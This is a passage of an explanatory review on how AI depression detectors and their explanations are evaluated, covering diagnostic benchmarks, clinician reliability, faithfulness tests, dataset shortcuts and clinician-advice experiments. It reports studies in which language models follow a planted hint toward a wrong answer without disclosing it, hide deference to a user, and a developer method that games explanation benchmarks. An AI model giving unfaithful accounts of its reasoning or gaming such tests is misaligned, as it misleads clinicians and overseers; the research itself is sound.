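The same team tested newer models on 106 cases in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (2026). Instead of using a tree, the models checked each pair of diagnoses to see whether the patient needed both or whether one explained the other. OpenAI's o3-pro did best. With the check, it found 78% of the correct diagnoses, and 78% of the diagnoses it gave were correct. Without the check, the figures were 82% and 76%, so a stronger model may need less guidance to reach the right diagnosis. The team did not assess the models' written reasoning. In the one case where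 the person had no disorder, every model diagnosed at least one.

Models have more trouble when disorders overlap. *MentalBench* (Song, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses 24,750 artificial cases generated from diagnostic rules that psychiatrists had checked. GPT-5.1 was right on 94% of cases written like a complete medical chart, but on only 22% of cases where the evidence fitted two disorders and the right answer was to keep both open. It tended to choose one too early. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, was right on 53% of those cases, but on only 9% of cases where a further clue showed which disorder was correct, because it often failed to choose.

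The problem extends beyond psychiatry. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* describes a test on general medical cases in which every model failed at differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time but failed to name the final diagnosis less than 40% of the time. Differential diagnosis matters more to a clinician using a depression detector, because the detector flags a patient at the start of an assessment.

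### Experts are an unsteady standard

All these tests assume that experts know the right answer. For depression, two experts often give different ones.

Before publishing the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association tested how well clinicians agreed when using it. Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, report the results from 11 academic centers. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. The team measured agreement with *kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

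$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of patients on whom the clinicians agree, and $p_e$ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.28 for major depression in adults, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

Suppose two clinicians each diagnose major depression in 30 of the same 100 patients. They would agree on 58 patients by chance, and with a kappa of 0.28 they agree on about 70. They both diagnose depression in about 15 patients, and each alone diagnoses it in about 15 more. The second clinician would therefore consider a model that copied the first perfectly to be wrong about roughly 30 patients.

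The figure probably overstates how differently clinicians reason about the same facts. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, pointed out in Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression can fluctuate over several weeks and that the trials used two separate interviews. Patients may also tell two clinicians different things. Many patients had several disorders, and Regier and colleagues describe how one clinician might diagnose PTSD, depression and two other conditions while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. Still, the criteria for major depression had not changed from the previous edition, and the editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* calls the diagnosis's questionable reliability "obviously a problem".

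Regier and colleagues also blame the variety among patients who meet the criteria, which hundreds of symptom combinations can satisfy. Depression also appears differently across cultures and languages, and Bolegave and Bhattacharya warn that the English posts in their dataset may not reflect the full range. The World Health Organization's list of common presentations begins with persistent physical symptoms that have no clear cause. If a patient talks about aches and exhaustion but never about sadness, annotators used to a different way of describing depression might highlight very little.

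Replacing the experts with a language model would not give a steadier standard. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, made 880 automated raters by combining 11 models with different instructions and scoring methods, then applied them all to the same 189 interviews. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variation in scores, while stable differences between patients accounted for 10.5%. Two raters that met a common standard of accuracy disagreed about whether to flag a person 40% of the time. Adjusting their cut-offs with data from 40 people reduced this to about 20%.

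Lin's results also show why a consistent symptom profile can be misleading. The models' scores for the eight PHQ-8 symptoms usually agreed with one another, but the models with more consistent scores were no more accurate. A model can form one overall impression of a person and score every symptom to match, so the profile looks consistent even when the impression is wrong.

### Agreed rules instead of individual opinions

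Lin recalls a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists watched the same videotaped interviews and disagreed about the diagnoses. The profession responded with explicit criteria and structured interviews. Developers can likewise align explanations with published criteria, so that the explanations don't depend on the habits of the particular experts who annotated the data.

There is some evidence that language models score depression more like clinicians when they are given clinicians' conventions. *ADAPTS* (2026) describes models that rescored clinicians' interviews for depression and anxiety. The models ranked patients by severity much as the experts did, but their scores consistently differed from the experts'. Adding explicit clinical conventions to the instructions narrowed the difference. Sarma and colleagues' first study also used explicit rules, in the form of decision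 trees from a published handbook.

Somebody still has to choose the rules, and the choice can greatly change the results. When Lin instructed the models to count only symptoms that a person explicitly reported, the typical share of people flagged fell by 27 percentage points. Explicit criteria also do not guarantee agreement, since the clinicians in the field trials had them and still reached a kappa of only 0.28 for major depression.

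Agreed criteria are therefore more useful for checking whether an explanation covers the right steps than for deciding whether the diagnosis is correct. Two psychiatrists might disagree about whether Maria is depressed but would very likely agree that the explanation should have mentioned her thyroid. An evaluation could count how many of the eight steps an explanation addresses or marks as missing, and raters would probably agree on that count more often than the DepressionAgent psychiatrists agreed on "relevance".

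### Signs that clinicians don't use

Explanations that align strictly with diagnostic manuals can leave out valid signs of depression. A model might detect a sign that appears in no manual, such as a change in daily rhythm or sentence structure. An explanation that accurately reported this sign would get no credit for it on Bolegave and Bhattacharya's symptom measure. Dolan reports that Sarma's team has suggested using language models to look for diagnostic patterns beyond the current classifications.

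DepressionAgent's results are compatible with this idea. When Zhu and colleagues removed every sentence containing an explicit depression-related term, the system's accuracy fell from 92% to 87%. The remaining text may have contained real signs that clinicians overlook, but it could also have contained ordinary symptoms described in other words, or features peculiar to this collection of videos.

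Some unfamiliar signs are errors. In Lin's study, the automated raters flagged talkative people more often than their questionnaire scores would predict. They also more often flagged people with PTSD symptoms who had scored below the cut-off for depression. An explanation that cited how much a person talked could be faithful, but it would reveal a bias in the model.

Clinicians can't tell by judgment alone whether an unfamiliar sign is a discovery or a bias, because it looks odd either way. Regier and colleagues list the evidence psychiatrists use to test whether a diagnosis is valid, including whether patients have a similar course of illness, respond to the same treatments and have relatives with the same condition. Researchers could test a new sign similarly, by following new patients to see whether it predicts how they fare. Until then, a clinician could take the sign as a reason to ask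 more questions, but could not count it as one of the five symptoms needed for a diagnosis.

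## Does the explanation report what the model actually used?

An explanation can list all the right symptoms and still be wrong about what the model used. Psychiatrists judge an explanation by comparing it with what the patient said and what they know about depression, but neither shows how the model calculated its score. Unhappy people mention poor sleep, tiredness or low mood in most interviews, so a separate program could pick out those remarks and satisfy a psychiatrist, even if the model had based its score on something else.

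To test faithfulness, researchers change the model or its input and see what happens. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) did this and also compared explanations with human judgement. Annotators had marked the passages in film reviews that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. Attention weights matched those marks better than LIME did, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random highlighting scored 0.26. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.19 on average, against 0.13 for attention. Choosing the method whose highlights looked more sensible would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful one.

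### Removing the cited evidence

Suppose a detector reads an interview and gives a probability of depression of 0.82, and the explanation cites three phrases. To find out whether the model used them, a researcher runs it again on altered versions of the transcript:

| What the model reads | Probability of depression |
|---|---|
| The full transcript | 0.82 |
| The transcript without the three cited phrases | 0.35 |
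| Only the three cited phrases | 0.78 |
| The transcript without three random phrases | 0.79 |

DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for this test. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the probability falls without the cited evidence, and *sufficiency* is how far it falls when the model reads nothing else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=0.82-0.35=0.47$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=0.82-0.78=0.04$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency score close to zero. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means that the evidence is sufficient. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) describes faithful explanations as having "high sufficiency", so readers need to check whether high or low scores are better in each study.

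Both results support the explanation. Removing the cited phrases lowers the probability about 16 times as much as removing random ones, and the phrases alone nearly reproduce the original output. However, the model still gives a probability of 0.35 without them. If its average for patients in this clinic is 0.20, something else in the transcript is also raising the probability.

The test doesn't show why the phrases matter or whether 0.82 is right. The numbers could be the same whether the phrases describe symptoms ("can't sleep", "no energy", "hate myself") or refer to diagnosis and treatment ("my therapist", "my old diagnosis", "the tablets").

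A faithful explanation can also score badly on a removal test. If a patient mentions insomnia five times and the explanation cites one of those remarks, deleting it may not change the model's prediction, because the other four remain. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that removal tests can't distinguish this kind of repetition from an unfaithful explanation.

### Unnatural inputs

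The altered transcripts are also unlike anything in the model's training data, because it learned from whole interviews, not from three isolated phrases or interviews with gaps. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that a model's output on such inputs partly reflects chance factors in its training. Broken sentences might therefore account for part of the fall from 0.82 to 0.35.

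Removing the random phrases tests whether holes in the text are enough to lower the score. If they were, the score should have fallen noticeably, but it fell by only 0.03. This test is fair only if the random phrases are similar in length and grammar to the cited ones, because deleting "and then I" does less damage to a sentence than deleting "I can't see the point of anything".

Researchers have tried to make the inputs more natural. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) proposes weakening words in proportion to their importance instead of deleting them. Another option is to retrain the model on texts with words removed, but then the test evaluates the retrained model rather than the original one that the clinic uses.

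Developers can also cheat on these tests. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that detects when words have been removed from a text and changes the model's answer only in those cases. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the model's F1 score. It raised that of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65. A good score reported by a developer is therefore weak evidence unless someone independent can run the test and inspect the model.

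*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues against classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful, since any method will fail on some inputs. For a depression detector, it would be more useful to know how often the explanations are unfaithful and for which patients.

### Scrambling the model, rewording the input, comparing methods

Another test changes the model instead of the text. The researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, which erases anything it learned about depression, and produces the explanation again. If the explanation still highlights "hopeless" and "exhausted", it reflects the words in the transcript rather than what the model had learned. A language model that writes rationales for another model's scores could easily fail this test, because it could keep citing insomnia after the detector's weights were randomized. Passing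 the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an explanation can change along with the model and still be wrong.

Researchers can also test an explanation by making a trivial change to the input. If rewording a patient's "I haven't slept properly in weeks" as "For weeks I haven't slept properly" leaves the score at 0.82 but changes the main reason from sleep to guilt, a clinician shouldn't rely on either explanation. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* notes that this kind of test assumes the model treats the two inputs alike. One version compares explanations of the same text in different languages, but if the model processes the languages differently, faithful explanations should differ too.

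Two explanation methods are easy to compare, but the result is hard to interpret. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) notes that methods can disagree even when each is faithful, because they define importance differently. In the earlier example of a model that used sleep, activity and speech rate, poor sleep added 15 points on its own and 32 after the other two, and both figures are correct. Agreement doesn't prove that methods are faithful, because two that rely on unrealistic inputs can make the same mistake.

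### The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ

The best-documented shortcut in depression detection is in the DAIC-WOZ dataset. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) reports that 73 of the 131 performance figures in a 2026 review of language-based detection came from DAIC-WOZ or a related dataset, so a flaw in DAIC-WOZ matters a great deal.

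An animated interviewer called Ellie conducts the interviews. A person in another room controls her by choosing from 191 fixed prompts, from questions about sleep to "uh huh". Models that read both sides of the conversation had generally done better than those that read only the participant's answers, and their developers attributed this to the extra context. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the models were learning from Ellie's choice of questions.

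They trained Longformer, a language model for long documents, and a network that links words to the interviews they appear in. One version of each model read only the participant's words, and the other read only Ellie's. The team used the dataset's usual 107 interviews for training and 35 for evaluation. The table gives the macro F1 scores and the number of mistakes they imply.

| Model | Participant's words only | Ellie's words only |
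|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 72% (9 mistakes) | 84% (5 mistakes) |
| Word network | 85% (5 mistakes) | 88% (4 mistakes) |

The results of the word network's two versions differ by only one person, so they don't prove that Ellie's words are the better evidence. But a model given none of the participant's words should not be able to do this well. When the team flagged only the people whom both versions flagged, the score rose to 90%, the highest published for a text-only model on this dataset at the time.

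The word network also gives each word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so the team could see which words it relied on and where they came in the interview. In the version that was given participants' answers, these words were spread throughout the interview. In the version that was given Ellie's words, they were concentrated in the second half, where she asks about past mental health problems. The team confirmed this by training Longformer on half of Ellie's words at a time. The second half gave the full 84%, and the first half gave 60%.

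One interview shows how the shortcut works. Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression, and the participant says yes, at about the age of ten. Ellie then asks follow-up questions, including whether the participant still goes to therapy. The model relied on four of Ellie's questions in this passage, but not on the one about the diagnosis. Ellie may ask anyone that question, but a "yes" leads to particular follow-ups, so the model could infer the answer from them.

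The follow-up questions are informative, since people who have been depressed before are more likely to be depressed again. But this participant had stopped therapy as a teenager, and the label comes from a questionnaire about the past two weeks. A detector that relied on these questions would tend to miss undiagnosed patients, as would one that relied on the word "diagnosed".

Here a faithful explanation exposed the problem. A clinician who saw "do you still go to therapy now" highlighted in Ellie's half of the transcript would know something was wrong. If the developer had instead asked a language model to justify the same score, it would probably have cited the participant's reluctance to go to school and failed course of therapy, and a psychiatrist might well have accepted that. A removal test could still reveal the shortcut, because deleting the participant's remarks would leave the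 score unchanged, while deleting Ellie's follow-up questions would lower it.

### Later tests of the interviewer shortcut

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and ANDROIDS. ANDROIDS is a set of Italian interviews with diagnoses made by clinicians. On it, Longformer scored 98% from the interviewer's words and 79% from the participant's. The interviewers were told to say as little as possible, but a model could still learn from their questions about family, work and the past week.

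The results were less consistent on test interviews that the team had not used to choose its models. On E-DAIC, Longformer still did better with the interviewer's words (56% against 40%). On DAIC-WOZ, it did worse with them (53% against 68%), although it had done slightly better with them on the development interviews. So the shortcut exists in all three datasets, but its effect depends on the model and the sample.

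Removing the interviewer's side of the transcript doesn't remove the influence of the questions, because people answer what they are asked. Ishikawa and Duke compared passages with a lot of talk about symptoms to passages with little, taken from the same E-DAIC participants. A text model's probability of depression was 0.42 higher on average for the symptom-heavy passages, while an audio model's hardly changed. They point out that this signal isn't necessarily invalid, since clinicians listen for symptoms too. But a patient's score could be low simply because the conversation never reached the subject. A faithful explanation of that score would also be plausible, but the clinician would still need to know which symptoms the interviewer hadn't asked about.

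*Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) excludes ten DAIC-WOZ sessions because of other documented data problems. It treats the dataset as a controlled benchmark, not as evidence that a model is ready for clinics.

### Deleting the word "depression"

A detector may also depend on people saying that they are depressed. Zhu and colleagues examined this in the deletion test of DepressionAgent mentioned earlier, which used D-Vlog, a collection of YouTube video diaries. They first deleted only the depression-related words from the transcripts, and then every sentence containing one. The system still had the original sound and pictures.

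| Transcript | Accuracy | Share of depressed speakers found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.4% | 93.7% | 92.7% |
| Without the words | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Without the sentences | 86.9% | 82.7% | 92.9% |

Without the sentences that talk explicitly about depression, the system misses 17% of depressed speakers instead of 6%, though the speakers it flags are as likely as before to be depressed. The result for about one depressed speaker in nine therefore seems to have depended on those sentences. An explanation for one of these speakers that cited only a flat voice and a lowered gaze would be unfaithful.

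Zhu and colleagues reasonably conclude that the system uses more than diagnostic keywords. But the way D-Vlog's videos were found and labelled limits what the test can show. *MDD-Net* (2025) reports that the depressed videos came from searches for titles such as "my depression story", and the others from searches for "haul vlog" or "get ready with me". Annotators then read automatic transcripts for signs of depression. Someone describing a terrible year is easy to tell from someone unpacking shopping, even if neither says "depression". The deletions rule out dependence on a list of words, but the system may still rely on the subject of the video. A stricter test would compare depressed and non-depressed people talking about the same things.

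### Microphones, recording sites, sex, age and dialect

Some shortcuts have nothing to do with what anyone says. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reported that Alzheimer's disease could be detected with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent parts of one set of recordings. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections. They removed the speech and trained classifiers on what was left, mostly room noise and equipment hum.

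The result for depression is inconclusive because even the best classifiers, with or without the speech, did not do much better than a program that always answers "not depressed." About three-quarters of the participants in E-DAIC are not depressed, so such a program would have an F1 score of about 66%, weighted by group size. On the same measure, the classifiers scored 66% to 74% from silence and 66% to 75% from full recordings.

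Jouaiti and Ma's result for TORGO, a set of recordings of people with and without the speech disorder dysarthria, shows that an explanation can reveal a shortcut and then stop revealing it. SHAP indicated that the classifier relied mainly on loudness, which could depend on how close people sat to the microphone. The researchers therefore equalised the loudness and retrained the classifier. SHAP then gave the most weight to variation in the resonances of the voice, which a clinician could easily accept as a sign of disordered speech. Yet a classifier trained only on silence from the equalised recordings still scored 92%, so the two groups' recordings still differed in ways unrelated to speech. The second explanation may have correctly identified the features the classifier used, but it couldn't show why those features differed between the groups.

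Recording sites can cause the same problem. In a collection of recordings of people who stutter, a classifier identified where each recording was made with an F1 score of 89%, again from silence. If a hospital recorded most of the depressed patients in a dataset and a university recorded the healthy volunteers, a detector could learn to recognise the hospital. SHAP would list acoustic measurements without showing that the detector was using them to identify the hospital.

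A model can also use a person's sex as a shortcut. Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, found that gender bias in the DAIC-WOZ dataset can lead researchers to overstate their models' performance. Rebalancing the data and using raw audio reduced the problem. An explanation that cites "low pitch" might seem to describe a depressed voice when the model is using pitch to tell men from women.

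Automated raters can also get gender differences wrong when they work from text. In Lin's study, the participants' own questionnaires showed a small, statistically insignificant difference between women and men, but the ratings from 14% of the automated raters showed a significant difference, and those from 16% showed a difference in the opposite direction.

Age and dialect could affect a model's decisions in similar ways. Voices change with age, and speech-recognition software may make more mistakes with some dialects than others. Lin found that replacing manual transcripts with automatic ones typically changed 5% of the raters' decisions, and as many as 37% in the worst case. If the transcription errors were concentrated in one dialect, the changed decisions would be too, and an explanation based on the faulty transcript would not reveal this. Finding such a problem requires measuring error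 rates for each group and testing the model at new sites.

### Do a language model's reasons drive its answer?

A language model that writes a rationale for another model's score usually has no access to the calculation behind that score. Its rationale for its own score can also be wrong. *RFEval* (2026) notes that the generated text is itself an output and need not correspond to the computation that produced the answer.

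In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from medical licensing exams. They asked for an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Then, for one step at a time, they blanked out the information in the question that the step mentioned and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. But an exam question often contains several clues to the same answer, so a model may still have used information whose removal didn't change the answer.

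In another experiment, whose results are harder to dismiss, they added a line to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, although they had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the added line. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates may be out of date.

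A referral letter that says "probably depressed" could give a depression detector a similar hint. If the model followed the letter but wrote a rationale about sleep and fatigue, the clinician would mistake its answer for an independent opinion. A referral letter is less forceful than a statement of the correct answer, so the effect might be smaller. A clinic could measure the effect by running the model on the same transcript with and without the letter.

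*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) asked six mostly smaller models to name the clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. Removing a cited concept from the question changed the answer only 23% of the time, and only 19% when the concept was a symptom. That is a poor sign for depression, where nearly all the evidence is symptoms. Pairs of models agreed on the answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited, though some of that gap may come from different wording for the same idea.

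Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts mattered more for wrong answers (40%) than for right ones (21%), and suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts. Chance could also explain the difference. When they asked the same question repeatedly with nothing removed, 4% to 27% of answers differed from a model's usual one. A low-confidence answer may change on the second attempt whatever the researcher removes, and the test would count that change as evidence of faithfulness. Repeating each question unaltered, as a control, would distinguish chance from shortcuts.

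*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. It finds that models trained to think at length before answering are more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another comparison in which such models were substantially more faithful than others, although that comparison used only one kind of hint. But *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) reports that RFEval's tests showed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can make its reasoning less faithful without reducing its accuracy.

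These studies did not use depression interviews. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical reasoning. The closest evidence on depression is again from Lin. Some raters chose among lettered answers, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". When the letters were reversed, the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, although the interviews and symptom descriptions were the same. A rationale about the patient's symptoms would leave out the influence of the letters.

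### Designing for faithfulness

Developers can train models to disclose more of what influenced their answers. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that had changed its answer to match a user's opinion without saying so. After training, its reasoning stated that it was deferring to the user, so a reader could predict what it would have answered without that opinion. A depression detector trained the same way might disclose that it had relied on a referral letter.

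A more dependable approach is to restrict what the model can use. DeYoung and colleagues describe systems in which one part selects passages and a second part makes the prediction from those passages alone. A clinician who reads the passages has therefore seen all the evidence the second part used. But the first part has read the whole interview, and nobody knows why it chose those passages. It could learn to select a remark about sleep whenever Ellie asked about therapy, and the clinician would see only the remark about sleep.

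## Do explanations help clinicians catch the model's errors?

Even a faithful explanation protects a patient only if the clinician uses it to reject wrong advice. To test this, researchers give clinicians advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, vary the accompanying explanations, and compare the clinicians' decisions. The most detailed such experiment in depression care is about choosing an antidepressant. Most experiments on diagnosis come from other branches of medicine.

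### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians online, 195 of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose an antidepressant in 17 cases based on five invented patients. Five cases came with no advice. The other 12 each came with a list of five drugs, with one recommended above the rest, and each list was presented as the work of a different machine-learning model.

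The researchers had made up the advice. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to the best choices, 0.5 to fair ones and 0 to the worst. In eight cases the recommended drug was one of the best, and in the other four it was a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease.

The recommendations came with four kinds of explanation:

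- **None.** The clinician saw only the recommended drugs.
- **Placebo.** A sentence said that the recommendations were based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
- **Feature-based.** The screen highlighted four facts from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction.
- **Heuristic-based.** The screen gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

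A clinician's score was the average expert rating of the drugs they chose. Without advice, the average was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All four together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Incorrect advice lowered the score significantly, from 0.357 without advice to 0.299. Correct advice raised it to 0.384, but that gain was not significant. The lowest score, 0.262, came from incorrect advice with feature-based explanations. It was significantly below the score without advice but not significantly different from the scores with the other explanations. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that feature-based explanations made incorrect advice more harmful than giving no explanation, but it also gives no sign that they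 helped clinicians notice the errors.

The clinicians seemed largely unaware of the effect. On a scale of 1 to 5, their confidence averaged 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with incorrect advice. They rated incorrect advice slightly less helpful than correct advice (3.40 against 3.52), but it still made their choices less accurate.

Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The advice was right two times in three, so a clinician who always took the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but the average with advice was 0.356. Clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians with greater familiarity were also more confident and made slightly worse choices.

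*When is accuracy off-target?* (McCradden, 2021), a published reply, suggests why feature-based reasons might persuade clinicians. A list of facts about the patient resembles a clinician's own reasoning, so clinicians may think the model has weighed the whole case when it has predicted only one thing, such as the risk that the patient will stop taking the drug. This is plausible, but the differences between explanations were too uncertain to support it.

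McCradden also points out that accuracy means something different in treatment than in diagnosis. A patient may reasonably prefer a drug with milder side effects or one that insurance covers, even if experts would rank another first. Such preferences don't determine whether someone has major depression. The experiment shows that clinicians who treat depression can be swayed by wrong advice, but its numbers may not apply to models that detect depression.

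### How often must the advice be right?

The results of Jacobs and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how accurate advice must be to do more good than harm. Correct advice raised the average score by 0.027, and incorrect advice lowered it by 0.058. If a share $p$ of the advice is correct, the gains and losses balance when

$$0.027\,p=0.058\,(1-p)$$

$$p=\frac{0.058}{0.027+0.058}\approx 0.68$$

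So the advice has to be right about 68% of the time to leave clinicians no worse off. In the experiment it was right 67% of the time, which is why the average score was almost the same with advice (0.356) as without it (0.357).

The 68% is only a rough guide because the gain from correct advice was not statistically significant. To break even, the advice would have to be right 85% of the time if the true gain were 0.01, but only 54% of the time if it were 0.05. If correct advice brought no gain, any wrong advice would cause net harm. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 61% for advice with no explanation and 70% for advice with feature-based reasons, but these figures are even less certain.

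Because a clinician sees one result at a time, a depression detector's positive and negative results should be compared with the break-even point separately, rather than through overall accuracy. In the clinic of 1,000 patients described earlier, the PHQ-9 with a cut-off of 10 classifies 850 people (85%) correctly. Its negative results are right for 782 of 794 people (98%), but only a third of its flags are right. If flags influenced diagnoses as much as the recommendations in the experiment influenced prescriptions, they would do more harm than good.

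The calculation also counts every error equally. If a flag only prompts a full assessment, a false flag takes some of the clinic's time, while a correct one may lead to treatment the patient would otherwise have missed. A detector can then be worthwhile even if most of its flags are wrong, but it becomes dangerous when the clinician treats a flag as evidence for the diagnosis.

### Psychiatrists judging AI summaries and advice

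Some psychiatrists are wary of AI advice even when it is good. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) showed 83 Canadian psychiatrists, 58% of them still in training, the notes from four visits by a fictional patient with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. All participants read the same text, but half believed that AI had produced the summaries and recommendations, and half believed that the patient's psychiatrist had written them.

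On a scale of 1 to 5, correct recommendations averaged 3.13 when labelled as coming from an AI and 3.61 when labelled as coming from a psychiatrist. Incorrect ones averaged 1.75 and 1.86 respectively. Participants could evidently recognise a bad recommendation, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, whoever they thought had made it. They may have preferred the psychiatrist's advice partly because a treating psychiatrist knows the patient, which would be a good reason.

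Bad summaries were harder to recognise. Incorrect summaries averaged 2.95, compared with 3.60 for correct ones, a much smaller gap than for recommendations. One bad summary left out the patient's side effects and serious problems in her life. This matters for depression detectors because their explanations are often wrong in the same way, by leaving things out.

Maslej and colleagues measured ratings rather than decisions. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rated wrong advice lower, but it still affected what they prescribed.

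### Family doctors changing their minds

*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI advice changed a physician's decision. The study gave 420 American primary care physicians a description of a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The physicians first judged whether she was a good candidate for an antidepressant or an ADHD referral. They then read a short or long description of an AI tool, saw its recommendation and made a final decision.

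| First judgment | Tool's recommendation | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Not a good candidate | Treat or refer | 66.7% |
| Not a good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 18.2% |
| Good candidate | Do not treat or refer | 21.6% |
| Good candidate | Treat or refer | 4.6% |

Some physicians changed their decision even though the tool's advice matched their first one. This may be partly because they gave their first answer on a five-point scale and their last as a yes or no. Subtracting these changes leaves an effect of about 48 percentage points for advice to treat and 17 for advice not to treat.

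The asymmetry is worrying for a depression detector because a flag is a recommendation to act. But the tool also expressed more certainty when it recommended treatment, so the physicians may have responded to the certainty. The cases also had no agreed right answer, so some of the changes may have been improvements.

The long description of the tool affected decisions no more than the short one. It described the tool in general, so this finding is little evidence of how explaining an individual patient's result would affect decisions. The physicians also underestimated the tool's influence, or were reluctant to admit it. Among those who had judged the patient unsuitable and then received advice to treat, only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without the tool.

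### Highlighted evidence in autism cases

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool whose explanations resemble those of a symptom-based depression detector. The tool underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism, counts the criteria and suggests a diagnosis. In principle, this lets a clinician check every piece of evidence. Twenty-one doctors and trainees each read four real cases, two with the tool and two without, and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation.

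Clinicians were right 57.1% of the time with the tool and 66.7% without it, but the difference was not significant. With the tool, their accuracy was 62.5% when its suggestion was correct and 40.0% when it was incorrect. The 40.0% comes from only ten decisions about two children. Trainees made four of those decisions and were wrong each time, while fully trained clinicians made six and were right in four.

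In one case, the researchers had mistakenly left a sentence in a child's notes stating that the child had autism, but the tool suggested that the child did not. Of the six participants who saw this suggestion, two decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without the suggestion. These numbers are too small to prove that the tool misled anyone, but having the relevant text on the screen didn't ensure that people used it.

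### Explanations in general medicine

Larger experiments in other specialties also give little reason to expect explanations to help clinicians catch errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased AI recommendations. The biased recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not remove this effect.

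The format of an explanation can still make a difference. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others saw advice in one of three formats. The advice came from GPT-4, which much stronger models have since replaced.

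| Format of the advice | GPT-4's top diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with reasons | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

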